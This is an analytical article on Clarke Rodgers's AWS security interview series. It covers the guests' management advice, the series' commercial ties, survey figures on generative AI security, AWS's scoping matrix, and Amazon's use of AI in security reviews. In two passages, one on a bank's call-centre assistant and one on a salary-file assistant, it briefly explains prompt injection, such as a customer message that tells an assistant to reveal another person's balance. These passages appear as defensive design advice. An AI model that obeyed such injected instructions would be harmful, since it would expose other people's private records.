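# Clarke Rodgers and the AWS Executive Security Conversations series

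## The host, the format and the recurring advice

Clarke Rodgers is a former chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's data and systems. He works for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and hosts its series of video and podcast interviews with people who run security at AWS, elsewhere in Amazon and at other companies. The episodes appear on AWS Executive Insights, a website and podcast for business leaders, and are aimed at CISOs and the chief executives and directors they answer to. The early interviews covered the ordinary management of security. The series began to cover generative AI around the end of 2023 and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, in 2025.

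### From a reinsurer to AWS

According to his profile on the AWS website, Rodgers served in the US Marines, studied management information systems at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, and became CISO of Velogica at SCOR Global Life Americas, a life reinsurer (a company that insures life insurers). In 2015 he oversaw the complete move of one of the reinsurer's divisions to AWS. The division moved because of its strict security requirements, although such requirements kept some other companies out of the cloud at the time. It sought and obtained accreditation under Service Organization Control 2 (SOC 2), a way for a company to demonstrate that it protects sensitive data. AWS adds that the division's systems became more available and took less effort to run, though it gives no figures and has an obvious interest in presenting the move as a success.

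Rodgers joined AWS in 2016 and worked as an enterprise strategist, one of a group of former executives who advise customers' executives. Each member holds 100 to 200 customer meetings a year, according to AWS. He later became director of enterprise strategy, and by the time theCUBE (2025), a technology broadcaster, interviewed him at a conference in Las Vegas, he had moved to the Office of the CISO, within AWS's security organisation. His work is still largely talking with customers about security and the cloud.

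In those meetings, CISOs, other executives and board members kept asking Rodgers how AWS itself handled particular security problems, as he had when he was a customer. For many months he answered people one at a time. Then, as he explained in an undated post on AWS's Enterprise Strategy blog, he concluded that one person could not keep up with potentially millions of customers, and decided to put the questions to AWS's security leaders on camera. The post probably dates from 2022 or 2023, since it comes after the blog's review of 2021 and before several posts on AI.

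AWS already had an interview programme, *Verified*, in which Steve Schmidt, then the AWS CISO, talked with security chiefs from Netflix, Vodafone and Comcast. Rodgers's blog archive includes posts about those conversations. In his own series, the guests were from AWS.

The first season had seven videos with five people, all from AWS. Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer, talked about building a culture of security. Chad Woolf had two episodes on compliance, and Hart Rossman had two on helping customers and on measuring a security operations team. Merritt Baer discussed security as a strategic advantage, and Megan O'Neil discussed how to spread responsibility for security across a company.

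Rodgers drew five lessons from the season. The central one was to have a culture in which executives support security, everyone treats it as part of the job, and the most junior employee can raise a problem. The second was to automate anything staff have to do by hand more than once, and to increase the automated share every year. The third was the value of curiosity and ownership, two of Amazon's leadership principles. He linked them to the company's "correction of errors" process, in which staff keep asking why something went wrong until they find the true cause, then engineer a fix. The fourth was that the goal of a security programme is to reduce risk to the business, not to have a particular tool or a large team. The fifth was about people. Rodgers wrote that a company's next great security hire may not be a security expert, and that a network of security "ambassadors" or "guardians"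 is among the best ways to extend a small team's reach.

### Guests, names and format

By May 2024 the series was filming its third season, according to AWS's *Conversations with Security Leaders*. Its guests had become more senior and would soon become more varied. Rodgers has interviewed four people who have held the post of AWS CISO: Schmidt, CJ Moses, Chris Betz and Amy Herzog. Schmidt returned for AWS's *Right-Sizing Security Across Amazon Businesses* (2025), by then as chief security officer (CSO) of all Amazon, a post that covers physical as well as information security. AWS's *Security is in Our DNA* (2025) followed a month later and featured the AWS chief executive, Matt Garman. Guests from outside Amazon included two people from IBM and the security chiefs of 1Password, which sells password and access management, and Arctic Wolf, which monitors other companies' systems for attacks.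 George Gerchow, CSO of Bedrock Data, appeared in March 2026.

AWS has used several names for the series. It was "AWS Security Leaders" in the founding post and "Conversations with Security Leaders" on the 2024 page. A later hub, AWS's *Security leadership*, uses both the older name and "AWS security conversations", and the publicity for Herzog's interview, AWS's *Beyond Human Identity* (2026), introduced "AWS Executive Insights: Security Series". The surrounding podcast, which was still AWS's *Conversations with Leaders* in 2024, has also changed its name.

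Rodgers's series is only part of the podcast. Of the fifty episodes that AWS released between 27 May 2025 and 26 May 2026, only eight were mainly about security; others featured bankers, airline managers and an Olympic swimmer. One of the eight security episodes was also outside his series. In *The New Security Landscape*, released on 5 May 2026, Pascal Bornet interviewed Schmidt about AI agents.

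An episode usually has one guest, though the IBM conversation had two. The other seven security episodes from the same year each ran for 22 or 23 minutes. Earlier episodes varied more in length. Brandwine's interview ran for more than half an hour, while the part of Betz's first conversation that appears in AWS's *The Business of Security* lasts nine minutes. AWS publishes the interviews as video and audio, often with a transcript.

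Rodgers tends to begin with the guest's career, move on to how the guest runs a team or programme, and finish with hiring, advice or the future. He used the image of a crystal ball to ask Schmidt what security chiefs would be working on in the next year, and apologised: "It's the question." Many of his questions start from something customers have told him. He agrees with his guests far more than he challenges them, often by restating an answer in fewer words. This keeps the conversations brisk but leaves most of the guests' claims about Amazon untested.

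### Advice that recurs

The most concrete example of the idea that security belongs to everyone is a weekly meeting where, Garman told Rodgers, AWS's leaders review recent security issues. Almost all are near misses, problems that staff or another safeguard stopped before they could do harm. The leaders ask why each problem slipped through, debate remedies when no option is clearly right, and share the lesson with the other fifty or a hundred teams that may have the same weakness. Nobody gets shouted at, because Garman thinks a team that expects a scolding will hide its next problem, and then no one learns from it. He expects the CISO to tell him about urgent problems immediately rather than wait for the meeting, and considers two hours too late. He recommends that other chief executives hold a similar weekly meeting.

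Betz had heard about the meeting as a customer, when he worked at the bank Capital One. After he joined AWS, business and technology leaders at the meeting pressed him on whether his team was moving fast enough and staying ahead of attackers. The two accounts are consistent, which gives them some support, but both come from people who run the meeting, and neither man offers a measure of what it has achieved, such as fewer repeated faults. When Rodgers suggested that knowing the chief executive spends an hour a week on security strengthens the culture of the whole company, Garman said only, "I think that's probably true."

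Teams can face consequences even when no one is blamed. Garman also said that AWS will not launch a product that falls short on security, and that a team learns what the company expects the first time its launch is stopped. Many managers will feel this penalty to the product and its schedule as keenly as a reprimand.

Schmidt gave the most usable advice in the series on reporting to a board. He treats the directors as customers and avoids jargon. He uses the same format each time, built on the two or three measures that matter most, and always covers vulnerability management, which includes checking whether the company's computers are patched. He then addresses whatever the directors have asked about. He ends with current events, describing an attack on another company, why it did not affect Amazon, and which earlier investment made the difference. His example is multi-factor authentication,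 which asks users for more than a password. Amazon could tell its board that money spent on it eight or ten years earlier had kept out an attacker who got into another large company.

That last item helps a security chief with the hardest request in the job, which is asking for money to prevent something that has not happened yet. Schmidt did not mention that a board that hears mostly about attacks that missed will overestimate its defences, so the fixed measures are needed to correct that impression. Amazon's board is also an odd model for other companies. By Schmidt's account, it has unusual technical knowledge and a subcommittee that deals only with security, whereas many boards leave the subject to the audit committee. Betz was more cautious about templates. He told Rodgers that he had never seen two companies report in the same way, and advised CISOs to find out first who their directors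 are and what they know. Both men can be right, because a company may keep the same format from one meeting to the next even if it suits no other company.

When asked what makes a good security hire, Schmidt agreed with Rodgers's summary that "curiosity is king". He looks for someone who is not satisfied with the first explanation of a fault and asks why nobody noticed it sooner and why a programmer could make the mistake at all. Danielle Ruderman, who began as a programmer and now runs AWS's global programmes for customers' security chiefs, gave much the same answer in AWS's *Building a Diverse and Empowered Security Organization*. Candidates without the exact skills can still impress her if their careers or hobbies show that they explore things in depth.

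Brandwine had argued for this in the first season. In the transcript that AWS published, he said that some people naturally wonder how to break a system, for example by typing a negative number into a field or filling it with far too much data. He finds that habit very hard to teach and technical knowledge easy to teach. Betz, however, said in his second interview, *Invisible Security with AWS*, that he wants people who already understand security deeply and can adapt. Moses, in an interview that AWS published while he was CISO, said that he hires "builders", people who will write a program to search the logs so that ten colleagues do not have to read them. Guests mention curiosity more than any other trait, but some of them put more emphasis on other qualities.

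The remaining theme is that a security team should help the business get things done. Brandwine's team summed up its mission as "ship securely", and he pointed out that a service which never launches pleases no customers. Moses did not want a security team that was "a land of 'no'". Betz judges a security programme less by its statistics than by whether the rest of the company sees it as helpful, and he wants the secure way of doing a job to be the easy way. To place help close to the work, AWS trains "security champions" inside its product teams. A champion who thinks a launch is premature can call on the central security organisation for support. The theme has persisted as guests and technology have changed. AWS's summary of Gerchow's episode, *High Performing Security Teams in the AI Era* (2026), describes the security leader's move from "basement-level blocker" to business partner.

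Outside the series, Rodgers has also defended saying no. According to the description of Techstrong TV's *Saying No to Insecure IT Projects with AWS's Clarke Rodgers*, he holds that refusal remains the most powerful tool in security when a project is fundamentally unsafe. This conflicts less than it seems to with the advice to help, since Garman also stops launches. But a guest at AWS can talk about helping because the chief executive backs the occasional refusal. Brandwine made this point when he named executive support as the most important thing his team receives. A CISO who lacks that support and gives up saying no may have little leverage left.

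### Commercial interests

In the founding post, Rodgers described the series as "free of security and AWS service marketing". Brandwine's interview fits that description. Much of it is about how quickly his team answers emails, how it spots neglected tickets and how it tests that an old fault has not come back. When Rodgers asks what customers should do, Brandwine suggests they build something small and improve it every day, which requires no purchase.

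The description no longer fitted by 2025. Some mentions of AWS technology are needed to answer the question, since a CISO can hardly explain how AWS detects attackers without naming MadPot, its internal system for gathering threat intelligence, or Sonaris, which blocks known attackers. Other passages recommend AWS products. Betz explained that MadPot feeds GuardDuty, a threat-detection service for customers, and said that CodeWhisperer, an AI coding tool from AWS, had been "life changing" for some organisations. Schmidt argued that customers who ask for raw threat data would do better to receive it through a managed service. Garman said that security sets AWS apart from other cloud providers, and promoted Q transformation, a product for moving older systems to the cloud. Rodgers, the host, also made a sales argument when he told Garman that companies whose data is not in the cloud cannot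 use many of the new generative AI tools.

AWS's publicity for the interviews also promotes its services. In 2024 the notes to Rodgers's conversation with Tom Avant, the head of AWS security operations, linked to Amazon Bedrock, the service through which customers use AI models from Amazon and other companies. AWS also runs the related CISO Circles, closed meetings where customers' security chiefs talk with one another and with AWS. Ruderman said she judges the meetings by attendance, satisfaction and whether customers feel "more comfortable doing more with Amazon". She called the Circles a trust-building programme, a description that would also fit the interviews.

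Some outside guests come from companies that do business with AWS. 1Password (2025) announced a strategic collaboration agreement with AWS on 16 June 2025 to develop products together and expand joint selling. 1Password reported that its contracts through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, averaged four times the size, but did not say what it was comparing them with. Its CISO, Jacob DePriest, appeared on the podcast on 4 September. The episode with Arctic Wolf's CISO, Adam Marré, came out on 25 September, and Arctic Wolf (2025) announced its own agreement with AWS on 28 October, for a security platform that already ran on AWS infrastructure. The IBM guests had come to discuss research that IBM and AWS had done together.

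These dates show a business relationship that a listener would want to know about, but AWS leaves it out of its descriptions of the 1Password and Arctic Wolf episodes. Neither company's announcement mentions the podcast, and the dates do not show that anyone traded an agreement for an interview.

Rodgers, however, began with a question that customers were asking and that he had asked before he joined AWS. A weekly meeting without blame takes only time, and Schmidt's board report would work for a company that runs all its computers on its own premises. Schmidt and Betz both said that they buy the security software on staff laptops from outside vendors, because Amazon gains nothing by building its own. On limits for AI systems, Schmidt said that he did not care whose product a company used.

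The management advice therefore deserves more trust than the comparisons with competitors, as Betz's career illustrates. By July 2026, when Poireault interviewed him for *Google Cloud’s New CISO Chris Betz on Integrating AI in Cyber Defenses* (2026), Betz was working for Google, one of the rivals over which Garman had claimed an advantage. His advice to Rodgers about talking to directors applies at Google as well as it did at AWS, but he praised GuardDuty as part of his job at AWS.

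Listeners probably lose more from what the format leaves out than from its promotion. Garman explained at length why teams must be open about their mistakes, but he described AWS's near misses only in general terms and gave Rodgers no specific example. Schmidt's examples for the board are attacks that succeeded elsewhere. A CISO who wants to know how Amazon behaves when its own defences fail will learn the procedure from these interviews, but won't see it applied to a real case.

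## Episodes on adopting generative AI safely

When the series began covering generative AI, customers' chief executives were asking AWS which tools to use and how to tell whether they were secure. Adam Selipsky, then AWS's chief executive, described these questions to Rodgers in *Adam Selipsky on Security Culture, Gen AI, and Customer-Obsessed Decision Making*, an undated interview with a transcript, and answered them with a general principle. By July 2025, another guest had a method for working out which safeguards a company must supply itself.

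### One standard for every service

Selipsky said that generative AI should come with "exactly the same level of security" as anything else a customer uses. He was puzzled that people discussed the security of generative AI separately from that of business software. He said that if he offered a security-minded executive a wonderful new database with no security and promised to add some in version two, he would be thrown out and would deserve it.

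He says some early chatbots came out in roughly that state. Whatever users typed went out over the internet, and any resulting improvement to the model benefited all its other users. That was why so many companies temporarily banned the chatbots.

He was right about the worry but imprecise about the mechanism. Cloud services, including AWS's, also receive data over the internet. The danger for companies was that a chatbot's provider might keep their data and train a model on it. Employees' behaviour mattered too. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Securing generative AI*, the 2024 report behind the next episode, attributes data leaks to careless use of public tools and cites Samsung's ban of May 2023, which followed misuse by its own staff. Samsung would have had to decide what its engineers could paste into a chatbot even if the chatbot had excellent security.

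Selipsky's standard is sound as a minimum, but the old safeguards may not be enough to meet it. In IBM's *Enterprises’ best bet for the future* (2024), 81% of executives thought generative AI needed a fundamentally new model of security governance. A company can accept both views by keeping the standard and changing the safeguards.

Selipsky also used the principle to promote AWS. He said that competitors, whom he did not name, had treated security as less important, and that Amazon Bedrock had the same level of security as any other AWS service. Customers can check the claim about Bedrock by asking for the evidence they would want for a database, such as audit reports. His advice on spending does not favour any supplier. He said chief executives should work out where security matters most to their business and invest there first, because a maker of farm equipment and a social media company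 face different risks.

### The 76% figure

In AWS's *Securing Generative AI*, a 25-minute episode released on 18 June 2024, Rodgers talked with Dimple Ahluwalia and Ryan Dougherty of IBM about research by the two companies. According to AWS's description of the episode, the research showed that companies were not securing 76% of generative AI projects, and that 70% of executives said their organisations put innovation before security. Rodgers was one of the research report's five authors.

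Oxford Economics, a research firm, helped IBM survey 200 US-based executives in the third quarter of 2023, including chief executives, CISOs, chief information officers and chief data officers. All said they were at least moderately familiar with generative AI, and their organisations were already testing or introducing it. The 76% figure comes from subtracting the 24% of current projects that the report found "have a component to secure the initiatives". The 70% figure is rounded up from 69%. The report includes several of its survey questions, but not the ones that produced these two figures.

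An earlier publication casts doubt on the 24%. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Der CEO-Leitfaden zur generativen KI*, the German edition of a guide for chief executives, states in English that only 24% of executives' generative AI projects "will include a cybersecurity component within the next six months". McCurdy (2023), who announced the guide for IBM that October, also gave a sample of 200 leaders and the same 69%, so the two publications almost certainly used the same survey. By May 2024 the forecast had become a statement about current projects, and AWS then reported that the other 76% were not secured. TechTarget (2024) changed the finding again, reporting that 24% of respondents, rather than of projects, had a security component.

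In late 2023, 69% of the executives surveyed said that innovation came first, although 82% called secure and trustworthy AI essential to their business. These answers don't show whether anyone skipped a safeguard. The survey also can't show that three-quarters of projects lacked protection, because nobody inspected the projects, and one without its own security component may still be protected by the company's existing logins, encryption and monitoring.

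Another headline finding in the report has a similar problem: that organisations turn to outside products and partners for over 90% of their "gen AI security requirements". The finding is based on a question about how they were "enabling generative AI for security capabilities", which is about using AI for security work, not protecting AI. IBM and AWS both sell such products, and the report opens with a page on how each can help.

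The survey is now more than three years old, and newer ones measure companies rather than projects. The best is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), official statistics from DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, based on interviews with 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of that group, 24% had security practices for managing AI's risks, 38% planned to introduce them within a year and 31% had no plans. The match with IBM's 24% is a coincidence. Over half the businesses interviewed were very small, and some in the AI group were only considering AI, so they had nothing to secure yet.

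Larger organisations may be doing better. The respondents to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) include employers of more than 100,000 people. Of all respondents, 64% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. This 64% comprises 40% who repeated the assessment periodically and 24% who did it only once.

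IBM's annual study of data breaches is less encouraging. Its 2026 edition covered 602 organisations that had suffered a breach. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that 68% had no AI governance, up from 63% in 2025, and that the share requiring IT approval before deploying AI fell from 45% to 38%. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* notes that nearly half of the 68% were at least writing a policy.

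These samples are too different to combine into one trend. A company can assess a tool carefully before buying it but then fail to control what it can access. Only 40% of the organisations in the breach study used access controls on AI models and data, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). About one in five had suffered an attack on an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. IBM's summary gives no matching figure for organisations whose AI systems were not attacked, so the 92% figure does not show how much protection the controls gave.

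### Data, delay and the cloud

Garman's March 2025 interview, which AWS published with a transcript, is mostly about AWS's culture and weekly security meeting, but he also said he expected AI to open new routes for attackers and increase what AWS has to defend over the next three to five years. He thought it would help both attackers and the people trying to find flaws before they do.

He said customers increasingly see their data as one of their most valuable assets and worry about it leaking. He meant proprietary data as well as personal information. Proprietary data accounts for much of a company's value, and the data loses that value once others have it. He also included leaks to the wrong people inside the company, which a firm may overlook if it thinks only about hackers. The World Economic Forum survey later supported his point about customers' worry. In it, 34% named data leaks through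 generative AI as their leading concern about the technology for 2026, up from 22% a year before, while the share naming attackers' growing abilities fell from 47% to 29%.

Garman predicted that the speed of AI development would tempt companies to launch first and "go do security later". He refused to do this at AWS and expected it to be "the wrong choice" for others in the long run. Rodgers agreed that adding security at the end never seems to work. Garman said the market already had examples of how much more the late approach costs suppliers and customers, but he named none.

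McCurdy suggested that the executives in IBM's survey who put innovation first feared losing their lead over competitors while they waited for security, a risk that Garman did not discuss. Garman's argument is strongest for his own example, the decision about where to put the "isolation boundary" that keeps one customer's data apart from another's. A company can add monitoring to a finished product, but moving that boundary may mean rebuilding the product. A company risks much less by starting quickly on a small trial that uses only public information.

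Garman's claim that most customers' data is less secure on their own premises than in the cloud was weaker. He reasoned that AWS spends billions of dollars on security and its customers do not. AWS earns money when customers move to the cloud, and moments later he called these migrations "a huge tailwind to the growth of the business."

IBM's 2026 breach study is consistent with his claim but does not test it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that on-premises systems suffered more breaches than public, private or hybrid clouds. This is a count of breaches, and every organisation in the study had been breached. If those organisations kept most of their systems on their own premises, most breaches would occur there even if the cloud were no safer. Testing the claim would require breach rates for similar companies with similar data.

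There is also evidence that the cloud brings its own security failures. Akiba Saeedi, IBM's vice president of data security, told Infosecurity Magazine's *RSAC* that misconfiguration had become one of the most common ways into cloud systems. IBM's 2026 study found that it also caused some AI-related breaches. Garman's account of shared responsibility helps explain this. AWS protects the data centres and the hypervisor, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines separate. Customers must manage permissions, encryption, account keys and the security of their applications, and a mistake in any of these can expose data however well AWS protects its infrastructure.

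A company with neglected servers and competent cloud administrators will probably be safer after moving to the cloud, but Garman's claim about "most customers" remains unproven. Some also worry about who has legal power over the provider. According to the World Economic Forum, Copenhagen and some German federal agencies have begun moving to sovereign or regionally managed clouds, partly to avoid foreign control of their data. Garman accepted that there is often no obvious right answer about where to store data or who should hold the encryption keys.

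### Which duties fall to the customer

Generative AI complicates this division of responsibility, because a company can use a finished chatbot, build on somebody else's model or train its own. Matt Saner of AWS presented a tool for sorting out the differences, the Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix, in an episode of July 2025. Saner, in *Securing generative AI*, a blog post written with Mike Lapidakis, had introduced it in October 2023. The written guide, AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, divides uses of generative AI into five scopes, according to how much of the model and its data an organisation owns:

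- **Scope 1:** Staff use a public chatbot, for example to get ideas for a marketing campaign.
- **Scope 2:** The organisation buys business software with generative AI built in, such as a scheduling program that drafts agendas.
- **Scope 3:** It builds its own application on another company's model. AWS's example is a customer support chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model as material for its answer.
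- **Scope 4:** It fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on the organisation's own data, perhaps to summarise patient records in the style that doctors expect.
- **Scope 5:** It trains a model from scratch and owns every part of it.

An organisation then considers its use of generative AI under five security disciplines: governance and compliance, legal and privacy, risk management, controls, and resilience (keeping the service available).

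Suppose a bank lets its staff use a public chatbot, then builds an assistant to help its call centre answer customers. The assistant uses a hosted model and the bank's documents and account records. This moves the bank from scope 1 to scope 3 and changes its duties.

| Discipline | Staff use a public chatbot | The bank runs its own assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and compliance | Follow the provider's terms and keep confidential data out | Decide which bank data the assistant may use, and for what |
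| Legal and privacy | Check the chatbot provider's terms and privacy rules | Check the terms of both the hosting service and the model's maker, and meet privacy law for the records used |
| Risk management | Assess the provider's risks and safeguards | Work out how someone could attack the assistant itself |
| Controls | Set and enforce rules on who may use the chatbot and what they may enter | Confirm each user's identity and withhold records that the user may not see |
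| Resilience | Plan for an outage at the provider | Set time limits, handle failed requests and keep the document search running |

The hosting service still runs the underlying computers, and the model's maker remains responsible for the original training. The bank is responsible for the application and everything that passes through it. One new danger is prompt injection, in which someone writes an input that makes the model depart from its instructions. For example, a customer might send the bank a message with an instruction to reveal another person's balance. The model cannot reveal that balance if the application gives it only the records of the customer being served. The bank has to build that restriction because a model cannot determine which records each employee may see.

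Fine-tuning the model on old customer letters would take the bank into scope 4 and make customers' data hard to remove. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. AWS says the only fully effective way to remove data from a model is to delete it from the training material and train a new version. It therefore advises organisations to keep personal data out of training and instead supply it to the model when someone asks a question.

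A higher scope brings more duties but not always more risk. An employee who pastes account details into a public chatbot can do more harm than a well-built assistant, and the bank may be unable to get the data back. Launching the assistant does not end that risk, because staff who find it slow or unhelpful may return to the public chatbot without permission. Cybersecurity Dive reported that such unapproved use, known as shadow AI, played a part in 43% of security incidents in IBM's 2026 study, more than double the previous year's share. The bank therefore has to keep meeting its scope 1 duties alongside the new ones.

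The guide recommends several AWS products, including Bedrock Guardrails, but a company can sort its projects into the five scopes whichever supplier it uses. Brown writes in *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, AWS's later version for AI agents, that the organisations referring to the matrix include OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security. The scopes do not rank uses by the harm a wrong answer could cause. An assistant that gives a branch's opening hours and one that recommends whom to refuse a loan can both belong in scope 3, so a bank must judge the stakes of each separately.

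## Episodes on using generative AI in Amazon's own security work

Most customers Rodgers met were asking how to secure generative AI. He heard much less about using it for security work, so he asked Tom Avant, Betz and Schmidt, who all ran security at Amazon, what their teams were doing. AWS published transcripts of all three interviews. AWS's *Scaling Security Operations in the Age of AI* (2024), the podcast version of Avant's interview, came out on 14 May. AWS dates Schmidt's interview to February 2025 but gives no date for Betz's. Rodgers asked Betz and Schmidt about the same three internal tools, which AWS had begun to discuss publicly over the previous year, so those two interviews probably took place within a few months of each other.

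### Routine work in the SOC

Avant runs the AWS security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for alerts around the clock and responds to them first. It handles physical as well as digital incidents and runs the badge system for AWS buildings. In AWS's transcript *How Will Generative AI Change Security Operations?*, he said that the SOC was starting to use generative AI to create automated responses for some customers. It was also identifying the most common requests so that software could send people straight to a solution. He wanted to "remove the human completely from that chain" for requests that need no human judgement.

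This extends a rule that Avant applies to all the SOC's work: "Scale through humans as a last resort." Other teams like to hand the SOC their chores because it is open day and night. He asks whether the job would benefit the business or is just work that nobody else wants. If it's just unwanted work, he tells the team to automate it. He tells his own staff that their job is to put themselves out of a job, though he doesn't know whether they ever will. AWS's introduction to the same transcript says flatly that AI won't replace the SOC.

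Avant tracks the average time his team takes to detect and resolve a problem, but he gave Rodgers no figures, so listeners can't tell what automation changed. How often a request comes in is also a poor guide to whether it needs judgement. Forgotten passwords are among the most common requests in any company, but the person asking for a reset may be an impostor.

When Rodgers asked how attackers might use generative AI, Avant talked mostly about employees. He said people were so keen to try the technology that they downloaded tools without knowing what the tools were. He wants a security team to check a tool before it spreads, because otherwise the team has to clean up while the tool is still spreading.

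He then named regulation as another threat, which he admitted was an uncommon choice. AWS was entering more countries, and more of them wanted sovereign clouds. Compliance had once been an afterthought, but his colleagues now discussed it first. Rodgers had noticed the same change among customers, who were considering privacy and legal duties while a product was still an idea.

### Answers in seconds

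Betz, then AWS CISO, wanted computers to handle routine or well-understood tasks so that his engineers could work on hard problems. His first example in the AWS interview *Invisible Security with AWS* also came from the SOC. At the end of a shift, engineers hand their open incidents to colleagues in another part of the world. They used to spend time writing up what had happened, and their colleagues then spent time reading it. Generative AI now takes the notes and writes a summary, and the next engineer looks into the details where necessary.

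Betz said this had made the work faster, better and more enjoyable. But a summary can leave out a detail, and the incoming engineer would not know to look for it.

AWS's developers also benefit. They often ask the security team for the best way to build something, and waiting hours or days for a reply holds them up even when the question has a standard answer. AWS introduced AI tools that answer standard questions in seconds, while questions that need new thinking go to an engineer. Betz said his team can quickly identify the questions a tool isn't ready to answer. He did not explain how, and an engineer might never see a tool's confident wrong answer to a question that looked easy.

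His remaining example came from customers rather than AWS's own staff. Analysts in some customers' SOCs used to work through spreadsheets of alerts, running queries by hand to piece together what an intruder might have done. With CodeWhisperer, people who were not primarily programmers could write a small tool to do this. Writing the tool took minutes and running it took seconds, whereas the manual work had taken hours. The code also records how the analyst reached a result, so colleagues can follow it. But any mistake in the code will recur each time it runs, so Betz's later advice in Computing's *Why AWS doesn’t let AI run the show (yet)* applies to these tools. He recommended treating AI output like any other untrusted input and testing generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before using it in production.

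Betz gave no measurements for any of the three examples. He compared times loosely for the developers' questions and the customers' analysts, without averages, the number of cases or an error rate, and gave no times at all for the shift handovers. He also said, without figures, that customers who checked their code with the same AWS product had fewer findings in security reviews and fewer fixes after release. His account is believable because language models are well suited to summarising notes and answering standard questions, but a CISO could not use it to estimate the benefit elsewhere.

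Rodgers said that executives at many customers have told their staff to use generative AI for something. Betz said he doesn't have to direct this work. He gives teams the freedom and resources to experiment and accepts that some attempts will fail. This approach is probably better for a tool like the handover summary, because the people who do the handovers know which part of the job is tedious.

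### The 60 to 70% forecast

Schmidt thought the most effective use of generative AI so far was in application security reviews, which check software for flaws. AWS reviews every feature before launch, which takes more engineers than most companies have in their entire security teams. He described the use of AI in reviews as "still in the science stage", but expected it to cut the human workload by 60 to 70% over time.

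Suppose a team has 1,000 hours for reviews and spends 20 on each of 50 applications. If Schmidt's forecast is right, the team would save 600 to 700 hours. A 65% cut would leave 7 hours of human work per review, so the same 50 applications would take 350 hours and the team would have 650 left. It could spend 350 of those on 50 previously unreviewed applications and the other 300 on giving the ten most sensitive applications an extra 30 hours each.

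Rodgers assumed that the hours saved would go to other security problems, but Schmidt said they would go back into reviews, which could then cover more of Amazon. Its other businesses had lacked the resources to review everything, as AWS does, and Schmidt had said earlier in the interview that attackers get in through the small part of a company that people thought unimportant. Reviews could also go deeper, because AI would deal with the simple faults and leave engineers the problems "that only a human can go into".

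Schmidt also listed lower costs among the benefits, but a company that cuts staff to save money cannot also use the hours the AI frees up. If it cuts the review team by 65%, it gets roughly its old coverage for less money, and no one has time to look for what the AI missed. His forecast also had no deadline, which makes it hard to prove wrong.

He wanted people to oversee the work because a model can make mistakes, and someone has to judge whether its decision is correct. He thought anyone who said generative AI could solve every security problem probably didn't understand what was going on. Elsewhere in the interview, he said Amazon's security staff sometimes notice that a seemingly harmless event becomes interesting when they combine it with something else they have seen, a judgement no system could yet make. He said oversight was needed "at least right now", so he was describing the tools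 of early 2025 and left open whether people would always be necessary.

### Who may see the salary file

Schmidt predicted that security chiefs would spend the next year finding out where their companies used generative AI and whether their RAG systems checked what each user was allowed to see. An answer should contain only what that person may see at that moment, from that place and on that device. He said most people had not thought about the problem and the software industry had not completely solved it.

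Take a company whose internal assistant can search a file of everyone's salaries. Priya works in payroll and may read the whole file. Daniel is an engineer and may see only his own pay. If the company has built the assistant properly, this is what happens when Daniel asks what his manager earns:

1. The system confirms that he is Daniel, which is authentication, and notes his job, device, location and the time.
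2. It searches the company's documents and finds the salary file.
3. It checks what Daniel may see under those conditions, which is authorisation, and removes every row except his own.
4. The model receives what is left and writes an answer. It can tell Daniel his own salary but not his manager's.

As with the bank's assistant, the check has to come before the model receives the text, or prompt injection could expose the whole file.

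Priya's permission also depends on the circumstances. On Tuesday morning, at the office and on a fully patched company laptop, she asks for the design team's salaries and gets them. If the same request arrives on Saturday night from a hotel abroad, on a tablet the company doesn't manage, the system should withhold the file because somebody may have stolen her password. Schmidt said that Amazon's internal systems already take into account whether a laptop is patched, where it is, the day and hour, and whether the request is normal for that person and for others in the same job. Permissions also change, so if Priya moves to marketing on Monday, a system that relies on last week's copy of them will still show her the salaries.

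A secret can leak even when a system correctly checks who may see each document. Suppose everyone may see each team's average pay, and Daniel and one colleague form a team with an average of £55,000. Daniel earns £50,000, so he can work out that his colleague earns £60,000. Schmidt did not discuss this kind of leak, but it is another reason to agree with him that the problem is "not trivial".

### What Amazon has reported since

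Schmidt described the reviews in more detail in an undated, apparently later interview published by The Stack, a technology news site. Amazon had trained models on its past security reviews, including the changes that fixed each flaw, to flag similar problems in new applications for a person to check. His teams review thousands of applications a month, and a review could once add months to a project. He said the models had made the process significantly faster and let new engineers draw on what their senior colleagues had found over the years. He did not say how many hours the models had saved.

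Amazon's published figures measure other work. According to a summary in Briefly's *Amazon security boss*, CJ Moses, by then Amazon's CISO, told The Register that AI had made penetration testing over 40% more efficient. In penetration testing, testers attack a company's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. If Moses meant that each hour of work now produces 40% more testing, a test takes about 29% fewer hours. If he meant that costs fell by 40%, the saving is still well short of 60%. Amazon was holding hiring flat while it added services and code, though it was not replacing security staff with AI. Some of the saving therefore goes toward keeping up with growth, a use Schmidt had not mentioned to Rodgers.

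In AWS's April 2026 post *Building AI defenses at scale*, Herzog, the AWS CISO, said AI had cut the time engineers spend analysing security logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes. She did not say whether this was the time for one investigation or for a day's work, or how often the system missed something.

AWS also sells this kind of help. On 2 December 2025, it announced a preview of AWS Security Agent, which reviews software against a customer's own rules and runs penetration tests (AWS, 2025). An AWS vice president later said that tests that had taken two to six weeks took one or two days with the agent, according to Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps*. Those figures measure elapsed time, and working hours may not have fallen as much. The agent also tries to exploit each suspected flaw to confirm that it is real, so it does part of the checking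 that Schmidt had reserved for people.

In a 2025 conference talk, Brandwine recommended precision and recall as better measures for judging AI, according to an automatically generated article on DEV Community. Suppose an application has 20 flaws, and a tool reports 16, of which 12 are real. Its precision is 12 out of 16, or 75%, and its recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The four false alarms waste engineers' time, but the eight missed flaws are more dangerous because they may go out with the product. Amazon did not give precision or recall with the figures above.

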